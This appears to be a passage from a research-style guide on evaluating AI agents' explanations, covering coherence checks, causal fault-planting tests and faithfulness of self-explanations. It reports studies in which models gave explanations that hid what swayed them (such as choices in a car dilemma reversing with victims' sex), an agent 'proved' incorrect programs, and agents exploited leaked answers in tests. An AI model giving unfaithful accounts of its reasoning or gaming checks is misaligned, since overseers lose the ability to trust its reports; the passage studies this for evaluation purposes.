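*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives two standards for splitting a text into claims. If the text is true, every extracted claim must be true, and together the claims must cover everything checkable in the text. Splitting has no natural stopping point, since "California has banned plastic bags" also implies that California exists. For an agent's explanation, a practical rule is to separate two claims if one could be true and the other false.

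The agent's three sentences about loop interchange contain six claims.

| No. | Claim | Kind | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inner loop jumps around in memory. | Observation | – |
| 2 | Most of the inner loop's reads miss the cache. | Observation | – |
| 3 | The jumping causes the misses. | Cause | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Turning on loop interchange will cut the cache misses. | Prediction | 3 |
| 5 | Turning on loop interchange will make the program faster. | Prediction | 4 |
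| 6 | The agent is choosing loop interchange because of the high miss rate. | Choice | 2 |

Claim 3 comes entirely from the word "so", which is easy to overlook. The evaluator should mark the link from claim 4 to claim 5 as an interpretation, because the agent wrote "and", not "and thereby", and vectorization could also explain a speed-up. Claim 6 is the only claim about the agent's own decision.

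The last column follows *Thought Anchors* (2025), which used a language model to label each sentence of reasoning with its function and the earlier sentences it depended on. Repetitions count once, so "the high miss rate" in the agent's third sentence adds no new observation.

A language model can also do the splitting. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from factual answers. One claim misstated its source, and 13 made no sense on their own, for instance because they contained an unexplained "it". Explanations may be harder to split than factual answers because much of their meaning depends on connecting words such as "so".

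### What to look for

The evaluator now takes the agent's claims as given and checks whether they fit together. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) helpfully adds that the evaluator may not fill a gap in the reasoning with facts found only in the evidence. Otherwise, an evaluator who knows the evidence could repair the argument without noticing.

She first looks for contradictions. Six claims make 15 pairs, few enough to compare one by one, although three claims can conflict even if no two of them do.

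She then checks each step. Claim 4 follows from claim 3 only if interchange stops the loop from jumping around in memory. Any engineer would grant this, so she can supply it, but she should record it as her own addition. Claim 5 holds only if the program spends much of its time waiting for memory, since otherwise fewer misses won't make it noticeably faster. The agent never says that it does, so the argument can fall short of its conclusion even if every other step is sound.

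The action must also fit the diagnosis. An agent that blames slow disk reads and then turns on loop interchange fails this check. An action can fit the diagnosis even if the agent chose it for another reason.

Finally, the evaluator asks the same question in different words, with the same measurements, and sees whether the claims about the program change. She should also repeat the original wording several times to learn how much the answers vary anyway. If the agent blames the cache under one wording and wrongly predicted branches under another, each explanation may be coherent by itself, but the agent has no stable diagnosis. This result belongs in a separate column from the coherence of any single text. (An agent's reports about its own decisions can shift with wording too, which is a separate problem.)

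### Three methods and their error rates

A person can do all this by hand for a few explanations. For thousands, researchers use entailment models, language models as judges, or formal logic.

An *entailment model* estimates the probability that a conclusion follows from some premises. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method that uses such a model to check each step against the starting claims and only the earlier steps that passed, so that one bad step can't support the next. If an earlier step is doubtful, ARES averages the results with and without it, weighted by the step's probability. Suppose claim 3 has a probability of 0.9, and claim 4 has a probability of 0.9 with claim 3 as a premise and 0.3 without it. Claim 4 then scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

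The number of cases doubles with every extra claim, so ARES samples them. To estimate the scores of *m* steps to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²) samples. Estimating the scores of the three steps from claim 3 to claim 5 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 240 samples. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so if the entailment model wrongly treats a file's name as evidence about its cache misses, more samples won't correct the score.

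PRMBench tests how well a method finds faulty reasoning steps. ARES had an average recall of 0.68 across sound and faulty steps, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary language-model judge. Giving every step the same label would score 0.50. ARES's large advantage over its rivals came on very long artificial chains of reasoning, in which early errors spread, so it offers little advantage for a three-sentence explanation.

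A *judge* is a language model that reads the explanation and gives a verdict. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to judge mathematics solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The researchers had shuffled the steps, removed one, substituted a circular argument, or deleted a fact from the problem that the solution relied on. They instructed the judges, with examples, to mark such solutions down. The best judge, Claude Fable 5, still gave full marks to 17% of them, and GPT-5 gave full marks to 48%. All nine were right at least 90% of the time when the reasoning and answer were both good or both bad. Some of the lenient verdicts are understandable, since a shuffled solution still contains every claim it needs.

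In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted faults in explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes. Six models caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions, in which a necessary step was missing. People also caught more contradictions (69%) than omissions (39%), and they reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that something is absent. Listing possible faults in the prompt raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound explanations.

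*Formal checking* uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. To test whether a conclusion follows, the solver adds its denial to the premises and checks for a contradiction. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates each reasoning step into logic for the solver. If a step neither follows from the earlier ones nor contradicts them, the model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. To get from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", for instance, it adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. *VeriCoT* labels failed steps as contradictory, ungrounded or untranslatable.

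Only 45% of explanations passed for logic puzzles, 25% for biomedical questions and 15% for tax law. For logic puzzles, 94% of the explanations that passed had the right final answer, compared with 76% of all explanations. For tax law, the figures were 87% and 80%. For biomedical questions they were 84% and 81%, so a pass was little evidence of a right answer. Right answers are also only an indirect measure of coherence, because a coherent explanation can start from false premises.

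A failed check is even harder to interpret. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of Gemini 2.5's steps on one set of logic problems did not pass the solver, although 79% of its answers were right. A step may fail because the translation is poor or because the solver can't reach a result, so an evaluator shouldn't count it as incoherent without reading it.

Translation can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the compiler agent writes that the loop already runs along the rows and that interchange will make it do so. "Make it do so" implies that the loop doesn't do so yet. If the translator renders the second claim only as "after interchange, the loop runs along the rows", the translation loses this implication and the solver finds no contradiction. Formal checking works best for explanations whose main claims are about numbers, order or fixed rules.

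### False passes and how to catch them

A required format can make unrelated statements look like an argument, so coherence still needs testing in a set-up like Chacón Sartori's. The evaluator can replace the diagnosis in one program's form with a diagnosis taken from another's, choosing one that conflicts with the first program's observations. The judge's score should drop, and if it doesn't, the judge is rewarding the format.

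Fluent prose has a similar effect. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a small judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted 64% of a set of answers when it saw only the answers and 94% when it also saw the reasoning, while its accuracy fell from 55% to 41%. Tone also affects people. Park and colleagues found that participants reported errors in 41% of confidently worded explanations and 50% of hedged ones. The evaluator can test for these effects by rewriting the same claims in flat, clumsy sentences, which should not change the verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that length and other superficial features sway judges less when they reason before answering.

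It also helps to ask the judge for a list of faults, with claim numbers, rather than a score. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge scored several aspects of reasoning separately, but the scores all correlated at 0.9 or more. A "coherence score" may therefore be little more than the judge's general impression.

Knowing the outcome is a more serious problem. Sun and colleagues took faulty solutions that four open models had accepted and added one to the correct final answer without changing the reasoning. The models changed their verdicts in 50–87% of cases. Since only the answer had changed, it must have influenced how they judged the reasoning.

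A warning to ignore the outcome may not be enough. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of earlier scores in the one case where the researchers tried them. Nakayashiki had models write lessons from runs in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. Models that later read these lessons chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Telling the writers to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the figure to 7.5%. That experiment tested how models write lessons rather than how they judge coherence, but it also suggests that the evaluator should withhold the outcome.

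She can measure the effect with a design like that of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which keeps the judge and its instructions the same and changes only what the judge sees. She submits the same explanation under three conditions: with no outcome, with a report that the program became faster, and with a report that it became slower. Consistent differences between the verdicts show how far the outcome sways the judge.

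A judge with no information about the outcome may still approve a poor argument for loop interchange if it has learned that this technique often helps programs that multiply grids. The evaluator can rename loop interchange "setting A" and add a sentence saying that this setting swaps the order of the loops, so that the judge has to rely on the argument.

Vague explanations pass a coherence test most easily. "Memory behaviour may be limiting the program, so adjusting the loops could help" has too little detail to contradict anything. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a measure called evidence coverage, in which a judge lists every detail in the observations and calculates the share that the explanation addresses. An agent could score well by mentioning every reading without using any of them. The evaluator should therefore also replace the chosen action with another from the list, such as loop unrolling.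 If the explanation reads just as well, its diagnosis gives no reason to prefer the action the agent chose.

### Planting faults

Before relying on any of these methods, the evaluator should try it on faults she has put there herself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) does this by having a model introduce one mistake of a given type at a given step and record what it changed. For the compiler explanation, a small set might look like this:

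| Change | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Add "Hardly any of the loop's reads miss the cache." | Contradicts claim 2 |
| Add "The inner loop already runs along the rows." | Contradicts claim 1, given how C stores a grid |
| Give the file's name as the only reason for claim 4 | Claim 4 does not follow |
| Blame slow disk reads throughout, but keep the choice of interchange | The action does not fit the diagnosis |
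| Reword every sentence without changing its meaning | No new fault |

The first change should be easy to detect, but some models miss even plain contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test with 380 contradictory descriptions of the positions of objects on an imaginary map. GPT-4o recognised 15% of the contradictions, and o4-mini recognised 99%.

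An evaluator can also detect a broken formal check by running it on cases with known faults. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), an agent with no restrictions on how it set up and repaired its proofs "proved" the correctness of 98% of a set of correct programs and 98% of a set of incorrect ones. A sound solver doesn't prove false statements, so the agent was presumably proving something other than the programs' correctness. The evaluator can prevent this by settling the claims and their formal translation before the solver runs.

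She needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate from the planted set to interpret a verdict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations contain a contradiction and her test performs like Park and colleagues' human readers. It will flag 69 of the 100, along with about 140 of the 900 sound ones, so only a third of the flagged explanations will contain a contradiction. Of the roughly 790 that pass, about 4% will contain one. Because a pass is more reliable than a flag, she should reread the claims that triggered each flag before she calls an explanation incoherent.

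## Testing what the explanation says about causes in the world

A coherent explanation can still be false. The first five of the agent's six claims are about the program. Two are observations, which the evaluator can check by reading the code and counting the misses. The other three are claims about cause and effect, so to check them she has to change something and see what happens.

### Planting a cause and hiding it

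If nobody knows why an ordinary program is slow, the evaluator can't check the agent's explanation. She can avoid this problem by slowing down fast programs herself, for example by reversing the order of two loops in one program and making another copy its grids needlessly. Some programs should have grids small enough to fit in the cache, so that an agent that blames cache misses out of habit will be wrong.

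The agent must not be able to look up the answer. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents designed drones for a simulated mission, and the researchers found that their own software was revealing the name of the hidden scenario. When agents repeated this name in their reports, their drones' survival rate was on average 18.5 percentage points higher than after the researchers removed the name. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests of cloud-repair agents in which an agent could find the running program that caused the fault and switch it off.

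### From a claim to a prediction

The evaluator next turns each causal claim into a prediction that could fail, and writes it down before the run. Claim 4 might become "with interchange on and nothing else changed, cache misses fall by at least half". She then compares the program with and without interchange, alternating the two versions many times and varying incidental details of the set-up. Mytkowicz and colleagues propose this kind of randomizing to avoid bias, which none of the 133 papers they surveyed had dealt with adequately.

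If the misses don't fall, claim 4 is doubtful, unless the counter is too coarse to register the change. If they do fall, claim 4 has passed a fair test, but the evaluator has learned almost nothing about whether fewer misses made the program faster. Suppose she thinks fewer misses and vectorization are equally likely to have caused the speed-up. Interchange would probably cut the misses in either case. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of seeing them fall is 95% if fewer misses caused the speed-up and 90% if vectorization did. Seeing them fall then raises the probability that the agent's account is right from 50% to 51%.

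The same weakness affects any score that counts how often a predicted change appears, including Chacón Sartori's match rate. The evaluator can measure how easily predictions come true by swapping explanations between programs. If 40% of the predictions from swapped explanations come true, a match rate of 41% is no evidence that the original explanations are accurate, but if only 5% do, it is good evidence.

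The most informative experiments are those for which rival explanations predict different outcomes. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* calls an experiment "discriminating" if its outcome depends on which of the possible causes is present.

### Blocking the supposed route

The agent says that loop interchange saves time by reducing cache misses. To test this, the evaluator applies the interchange but keeps the number of misses at its old level. If the program still runs faster, that speedup has another cause.

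On a simulated processor, she can decide which reads miss the cache. On a real one, she could add reads of scattered data until the miss count returns to its earlier level. The extra reads take time even when they don't miss, so she also needs a comparison version with the same number of extra reads from data already in the cache. *How to benchmark* (Scherer, 2026) recommends a similar method for explaining why one program is faster than another, which is to add a slow part like the slower program's to the faster one and see whether the two then perform alike.

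The invented run times below, in seconds, show what the evaluator might find if she could set the loop order and the misses separately.

| What is really happening | Interchange off, misses high | Interchange on, misses held high | Interchange off, misses lowered | Interchange on, misses low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer misses save the time | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Vectorization saves the time | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
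| Each saves some time | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| The gain mostly needs both | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

An ordinary before-and-after test measures only the drop from ten seconds to six, which is the same in every row. Keeping the number of misses high after the change is more informative. If the program still takes six seconds, the explanation is wrong. If it takes nine, fewer misses account for three of the four seconds saved.

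If it takes ten, the agent may be right, but the last row also gives ten. There, the processor calculates and fetches data at the same time, so the slower of the two jobs sets the run time. Vectorization speeds up the calculation, but the run time doesn't fall until the processor stops waiting for memory. To rule this out, the evaluator has to lower the misses *without* interchange. That tests whether fewer misses are enough to produce the gain, while blocking the route only tests whether the gain needs them.

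Such experiments are also practical on real software. *Coz* (2016) describes a tool that runs experiments on individual lines of a running program to predict how much speeding up each line would speed up the whole program.

### Agents that cured what they could not diagnose

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* applies this approach to artificial biology. Each system is a simulated network of 20 genes that regulate one another, with three outside signals and three measurable traits. The researchers introduce one fault by fixing a gene at high or low activity or leaving a signal permanently on, which pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can raise or lower a gene's activity, block genes, switch on signals and observe the traits. The genes have invented names so that memorized biology doesn't help.

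The agent has to name the faulty component and the type of fault before it may try a cure. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), which introduced these networks, explains that an agent could otherwise try cures until one worked and then infer a diagnosis from it.

Seven models each investigated 20 networks of medium difficulty. The table gives their average scores, with half marks for naming the right component but the wrong type of fault.

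| Model | Traits restored | Fault diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |

Opus therefore cured nine of the 20 networks without identifying what was wrong with them, and Sonnet cured 13. GPT-4o's cures were no better than doing nothing, which scored 15% because random variation sometimes moved a borderline trait back into range.

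Several genes affect each trait, so a cure can work even if the diagnosis is wrong. In one session that Gogleva and colleagues reproduce, Opus concluded that gene G012 was stuck at high activity. Blocking G012 brought every trait back to normal, but the real fault was that G018 was stuck at low activity.

The researchers then looked for where the diagnoses went wrong, using 420 sessions on 60 networks of varying difficulty. Too little experimentation didn't explain the errors, since within each model the longer investigations succeeded no more often than the shorter ones (26% against 29%). The evidence was usually available, since the experiments on offer could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 networks. Where an experiment could rule out a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, yet diagnosed only 30% of those cases correctly. They usually had time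 to use the result, with a median of 16 further experiments after it. In one session, an agent tested gene G008 in three ways, and each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. Fourteen experiments later, the agent incorrectly diagnosed a fault in G008, but its cure still worked.

The researchers gave all seven models the same records from 43 investigations to find out why agents made so little use of their evidence. When the models also received two candidate faults and the predicted results of every experiment under each, they chose the right fault in 88–100% of cases. Without the predictions, they chose correctly in 51–74% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models can recognize decisive evidence but struggle to work out what results to expect from each possible cause.

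One result fits this conclusion poorly. Qwen 3.5 named the right fault in 77% of cases when given no candidates, but in only 53% when choosing between two. A model that can find the fault unaided should be able to choose it from a pair, so the form of the question may matter as well. The models were also poor at recognizing inconclusive results. When the two predictions differed by less than the random variation, the right answer was "undetermined", but the models gave it only 30–53% of the time and otherwise mostly chose one of the predictions.

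In the successful investigations, the agent had usually both increased and decreased the true cause, for example by blocking a gene in one experiment and boosting it in another. Agents made the right diagnosis in 71% of the sessions where they did this, in 4% of those where they changed the cause in only one direction, and in none of those where they never changed it. This doesn't show that two-way testing leads to the right diagnosis, because an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly. But two-way testing is still sensible, and the evaluator does it herself when she both holds the cache misses high and lowers them.

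The exact figures may change, since Gogleva and colleagues have warned that later fixes to their software affect some of their results, and the models are no longer the latest. The large gap for the strongest models is harder to dismiss, because in many cases the cure worked although the diagnosis was plainly wrong.

### Survival and understanding in *CausalGame*

The agents in *CausalGame* faced a different difficulty, misleading data. An agent divides protection among seven parts of a drone, such as the engine, the wing and the antenna. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, but it sees the damage only on those that return. It then submits a final design and a short report explaining it, and the researchers test the design on 1,000 drones.

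In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Drones whose antennas broke in bad weather were therefore more likely to survive, and most of the returning drones have broken antennas. This damage suggests that the antenna needs more protection, but the best design leaves it weak. In the other family, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both the drones' altitude and whether they fail, so altitude looks more important than it is.

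Thirty models attempted 14 such scenarios. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached an average survival rate of 68%, compared with 49% for the design the agents started with and 78–85% for the best possible designs. Separate language-model judges scored each session on a rubric that gave 11 of its 16 points for causal reasoning, which required identifying the mechanism, avoiding the misleading correlation, and describing the steps between cause and effect. Only 5–7% of sessions received any of these 11 points.

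Chen and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that survival and understanding are decoupled. In the antenna scenarios, the average score on the first causal criterion rose from 0.05 for the designs that did worst to 0.42 for those that did best. In the altitude scenarios, only two sessions came close to the best possible survival rate, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. Two sessions are too few to say much about how the scores are related, but they show that an agent can come close to the best rate without explaining why.

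The low scores may also be partly due to the rubric, which reserved high marks for explanations that gave intermediate steps and testable predictions as well as the right mechanism. An agent that wrote only "a working antenna gives the drone away" would have lost marks despite understanding the main point.

Some evidence suggests that the causal score measures something useful. Among agents whose trial designs had a survival rate of 75–85%, those that met all the causal criteria did 3 points better in the final test, while the others did 4.5 points worse. None of the rubric's other parts, such as citing data or reflecting on mistakes, made a clear difference.

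### Diagnosis and repair in cloud software

*SREGym* tests agents that maintain cloud services, using 90 faults planted in running software. The agent submits a written diagnosis, then tries to repair the system without learning whether the diagnosis was right. A language model compares the diagnosis with the known cause, and a program checks whether the system has recovered.

Clark and colleagues report how often repairs succeeded after correct and wrong diagnoses, a breakdown missing from Chacón Sartori's results. Depending on the agent and conditions, repairs succeeded in 68–89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 22–62% after a wrong one. Success was therefore much more likely after a correct diagnosis, but a correct diagnosis was neither necessary nor sufficient. Some of the difference may arise because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair.

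Some agents that repaired a fault after a wrong diagnosis made a lucky guess by matching a familiar symptom to a standard remedy, but others saw that the fault persisted, changed their minds and tried again. One agent averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. To learn what an agent believed when its repair worked, an evaluator should therefore ask for a second diagnosis just before the last attempt and grade both diagnoses.

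Explanations of bug fixes have similar problems. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) had experienced programmers check 1,756 explanations against the developers' own fixes, and 69% were wrong. In one case, a tool misdiagnosed the bug, but its faulty fix still passed every available test. The tools used older models, such as GPT-4o, so the rate may be lower today. The programmers also saw the tool's fix, and a bad fix may have led them to judge the explanation more harshly.

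### The choices and what they cost

In a simulation, the evaluator knows the whole mechanism and can work out the result of every experiment, including those the agent never ran. The researchers therefore knew that seven of their 60 gene networks had faults that no available experiment could have pinned down. An agent that gets one of these wrong has not necessarily reasoned badly, and the best answer would be that the evidence is insufficient to identify the fault. However, error rates in an invented world are weak evidence of how often the same mistakes occur in real work.

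A live system is more realistic, but the evaluator controls less of it. When Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the planted fault, Claude Code's success at diagnosis fell from 73% to 63%. Its success at repair stayed at about 76%, so an evaluator who measured only repairs would have missed the drop.

Recorded data require fewer resources than either, but the agent can't experiment, and its observations may be a biased sample. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a balanced sample instead of one dominated by survivors, average survival rose from 64% to 73%. Poor explanations can result from poor data, so the evaluator should vary what the agent can observe before blaming its reasoning.

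She also has to decide how to score the explanations. A rubric works for any explanation in prose, but the scores depend on the judge. In *SREGym*, where the judge answers nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis, its verdicts matched an expert's in 95 of 100 cases. In *CausalGame*, three judges agreed only moderately about causal reasoning. Measuring similarity to the wording of a reference answer is a poor substitute because correct explanations can be worded very differently, as *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) points out.

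The evaluator can instead have the agent predict the results of new interventions, which can be scored without a judge. But good predictions don't guarantee a good diagnosis. In the gene-network experiments, one comparison program had the formula behind the simulation but not the network. It scored 93% for predicting the effects of new interventions and 10% for diagnosis. The evaluator should therefore use predictions alongside a graded diagnosis.

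Tests with a single planted cause are the easiest to grade, but they can't show whether an agent notices that two causes work together. Some *SREGym* faults have two interacting causes. In one, a service abandons each request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. This does no harm until a brief slowdown under heavy load makes every request fail and retry at once. The retries then keep the system overloaded after the slowdown ends. No agent identified both causes of such a failure. One found the shortage of computing resources but dismissed the other cause as a consequence of it.

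### Explanations that are partly right

An agent that finds part of a joint cause has done better than one that finds nothing, but a single grade of right or wrong doesn't record the difference. Clark and colleagues assess separately whether a diagnosis names the component where the problem began, describes what is wrong with it, and gets the extent of the problem right. *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs* (2026) separately grades the explanations of where a bug is, why it occurs and how the fix changes the code, each for correctness, completeness and needless complexity. Completeness matters because an explanation can contain only true statements and still omit the main cause.

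Partial marks can mislead if they reward a lucky guess. In the gene networks, a permanently active signal can look just like a permanently active gene. Agents can tell them apart by switching the signal on, which changes nothing if the signal is already on. In 56 sessions where a signal was at fault, agents ran this test 36 times, but only one session earned any credit. It got half a mark for naming the right signal but the wrong type of fault. A half mark alone doesn't show whether the agent used the test result or guessed the signal, so the evaluator should keep the separate marks and look at the experiments behind them.

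If the explanation makes claims about amounts, the evaluator can grade it by how much of the difference it accounts for. In the row of invented figures where each cause saves some time, the agent's explanation covers three of the four seconds saved. Scherer accepts an explanation that accounts for most of a difference, so he would pass this one. If it covered only one of the four seconds, he would call it wrong and revise it to say that fewer misses *and some other factor* made the program faster. That is a good rule for someone publishing a result, but an evaluator testing an agent should also record that it named the larger cause and missed a smaller one, since a simple pass leaves out the missing second.

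Explanations can also differ in detail without disagreeing. "The program spends its time waiting for memory", "most reads miss the cache" and "the inner loop steps down the columns of the second grid" could all be true of the same program. The first is the safest because it is true in the most circumstances, but it helps an engineer least in choosing a fix. The evaluator should test each statement at the level of detail it claims, then check whether it is specific enough for its purpose. If the program waits for memory because it copies its grids needlessly, the first statement is true and the third is false, but the difference matters only to someone who needs to know which loop to change.

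An explanation may name a real cause at the wrong point in the causal chain. For example, a gene that passes on the effects of a fault elsewhere helps cause the symptoms, and blocking it may cure them, but it is the wrong answer to "which component is broken?" Before the test, the evaluator should decide whether she wants the origin of the problem or a good place to intervene, and ask the agent for that in the same words she will use to grade the answer.

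## Testing what the explanation says about the agent's own decision

The agent's sixth claim, that it chose loop interchange because of the high miss rate, could be false even if its first five claims are true. In that case, an engineer who measured only the program would find nothing wrong with the explanation, but she might wrongly expect the agent not to use interchange when misses are rare.

Nobody can yet read an agent's reasons directly from its internal activity, so most tests of the sixth claim compare what the agent writes with how its choices change. Researchers either change an input and check whether the explanation mentions that input, or check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the agent's choices in similar cases.

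### Changing an input and looking for it in the explanation

The first test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted cues in questions to sway a model's answers and then checked whether its reasoning mentioned them. For the compiler agent, it would have these steps:

1. Give the agent a task and record which setting it chooses.
2. Add one detail to the task, such as "The user likes loop interchange", and keep everything else the same.
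3. Record the new choice and the new explanation.
4. Note whether the choice changed and whether the explanation mentions the added detail.
5. Repeat with many tasks and many details.

The simplest score is the share of explanations that mention the detail, counting only cases in which the choice changed. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, point out that a model can easily cheat by repeating its whole input in every explanation. It then gets a perfect score because it always mentions the detail that mattered, but its explanations give no information about its decision.

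Counting the other cases too solves this problem. Suppose the evaluator tries 200 added details, of which 40 change the agent's choice and 160 do not. The invented figures below compare three agents.

| Agent | Mentions among the 40 that mattered | Mentions among the 160 that did not | Simple score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 30 | 32 | 75% | 0.48 |
| Mentions nearly everything | 36 | 144 | 90% | 0 |
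| Mentions everything | 40 | 160 | 100% | counted as 0 |

The simple score ranks the agents in the wrong order. The second agent mentions 90% of details whether or not they matter, so its mentions are no evidence that a detail changed its choice. Siegel and colleagues instead use the correlation between whether the detail changed the choice and whether the explanation mentions it, both recorded as yes or no. The selective agent mentions the detail in 62 cases and omits it in 138, so its correlation is (30 × 128 − 10 × 32) / √(62 × 138 × 40 × 160), or about 0.48. The formula gives zero divided by zero for the third agent, because its mentions never vary.

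The correlation also depends on how often the added details change the agent's choice. If half of them had changed the selective agent's choice, and its rates of mention had stayed the same (75% and 20%), its correlation would have been 0.55. An evaluator who compares two agents should therefore report both rates along with the correlation.

Siegel and colleagues applied the test to 62 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into common-sense questions and kept the 5% of insertions that sounded most natural. Larger models did better. Half of the models had been further trained to follow instructions, which made no clear difference overall. Their explanations seemed more faithful on some questions and less faithful on others, but much of this variation was due to length, since a longer explanation mentions more of the inserted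 words, whether or not they affected the answer.

However, an explanation can mention a detail without admitting that it influenced the decision. Siegel and colleagues detect mentions by matching words, so an agent that writes "the user likes loop interchange, but this did not affect my choice" would get credit for disclosure exactly when that denial is false. An evaluator with fewer explanations to check should read each one to see whether it says the detail affected the decision.

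Researchers can also catch a misleading explanation without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports on models that were asked pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a sensible-looking argument each time. A bias towards "yes" or "no" would explain this pattern, but the arguments didn't mention one. The rate was as high as 13% for one production model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned before answering.

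Such low rates are hard to interpret. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that capable models make fewer plain contradictions and fall for fewer planted cues. These tests therefore have less and less to measure. When a model ignores a cue, the evaluator cannot see whether it would have admitted to following it.

### Whether the explanation helps an observer predict

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases, which doesn't depend on tricking the model. An explanation that accurately describes how the model decides should improve those predictions.

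In the compiler example, an observer sees the original task and the agent's choice. She also sees a similar task that differs in one or two details, perhaps the miss rate and the size of the grids, and predicts what the agent will choose for it. She predicts again after reading the agent's explanation of its original choice. The evaluator then gives the agent the second task and sees which prediction was right.

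Suppose the observer is right about 70 of 100 similar tasks without the explanation and 79 with it. The explanation has added nine correct predictions out of a possible 30, a *normalized gain* of 30%. In general:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Dividing by the room for improvement makes easy and hard tasks comparable. An observer who goes from 90 correct predictions out of 100 to 93 also gains 30% of the possible improvement. But this second figure is much less certain, because each additional correct prediction raises it by ten percentage points.

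An agent that mentions everything does badly on this test. If its explanation lists the miss rate, the grid size, the user's remark and the name of the file, the observer still doesn't know which of them to watch.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or which group of people a car should spare. The questions came in 7,000 similar pairs, most of them drawn from real records so that the second case was as natural as the first. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as observers.

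Explanations raised observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes, so an evaluator should test an agent on the kind of decision it will make.

These averages include some very misleading explanations. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car go straight and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, so that going straight would kill the women, it chose to swerve. Its first explanation was coherent, but nothing in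 it suggested that the victims' sex mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

An explanation can help observers predict a model's decisions without identifying what caused them. For example, if the model writes "this was a close decision", an observer could infer that a small change may reverse it. The researchers also randomly varied whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer, so their main figures combine the two. The improvement in prediction is still the best evidence that models' accounts of themselves are informative on average, because uninformative explanations should not have helped the observers.

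### Training a model to name what influenced it

The input-change test gives a score, so developers can train models to improve it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* with two fairly small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They added a random word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" to each question, and balanced the data so that half of the additions changed the model's answer.

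They first trained the models to say yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. Before training, the models could hardly tell, and the correlation between their replies and the truth was between −0.01 and 0.11. Afterwards it was 0.54 and 0.55 for random words, and 0.66 and 0.61 for hints. If the data are balanced and the two kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.66 means being right about 83% of the time. But when these models had to explain their answers in their own words, they still failed to mention the influences they had learned to detect.

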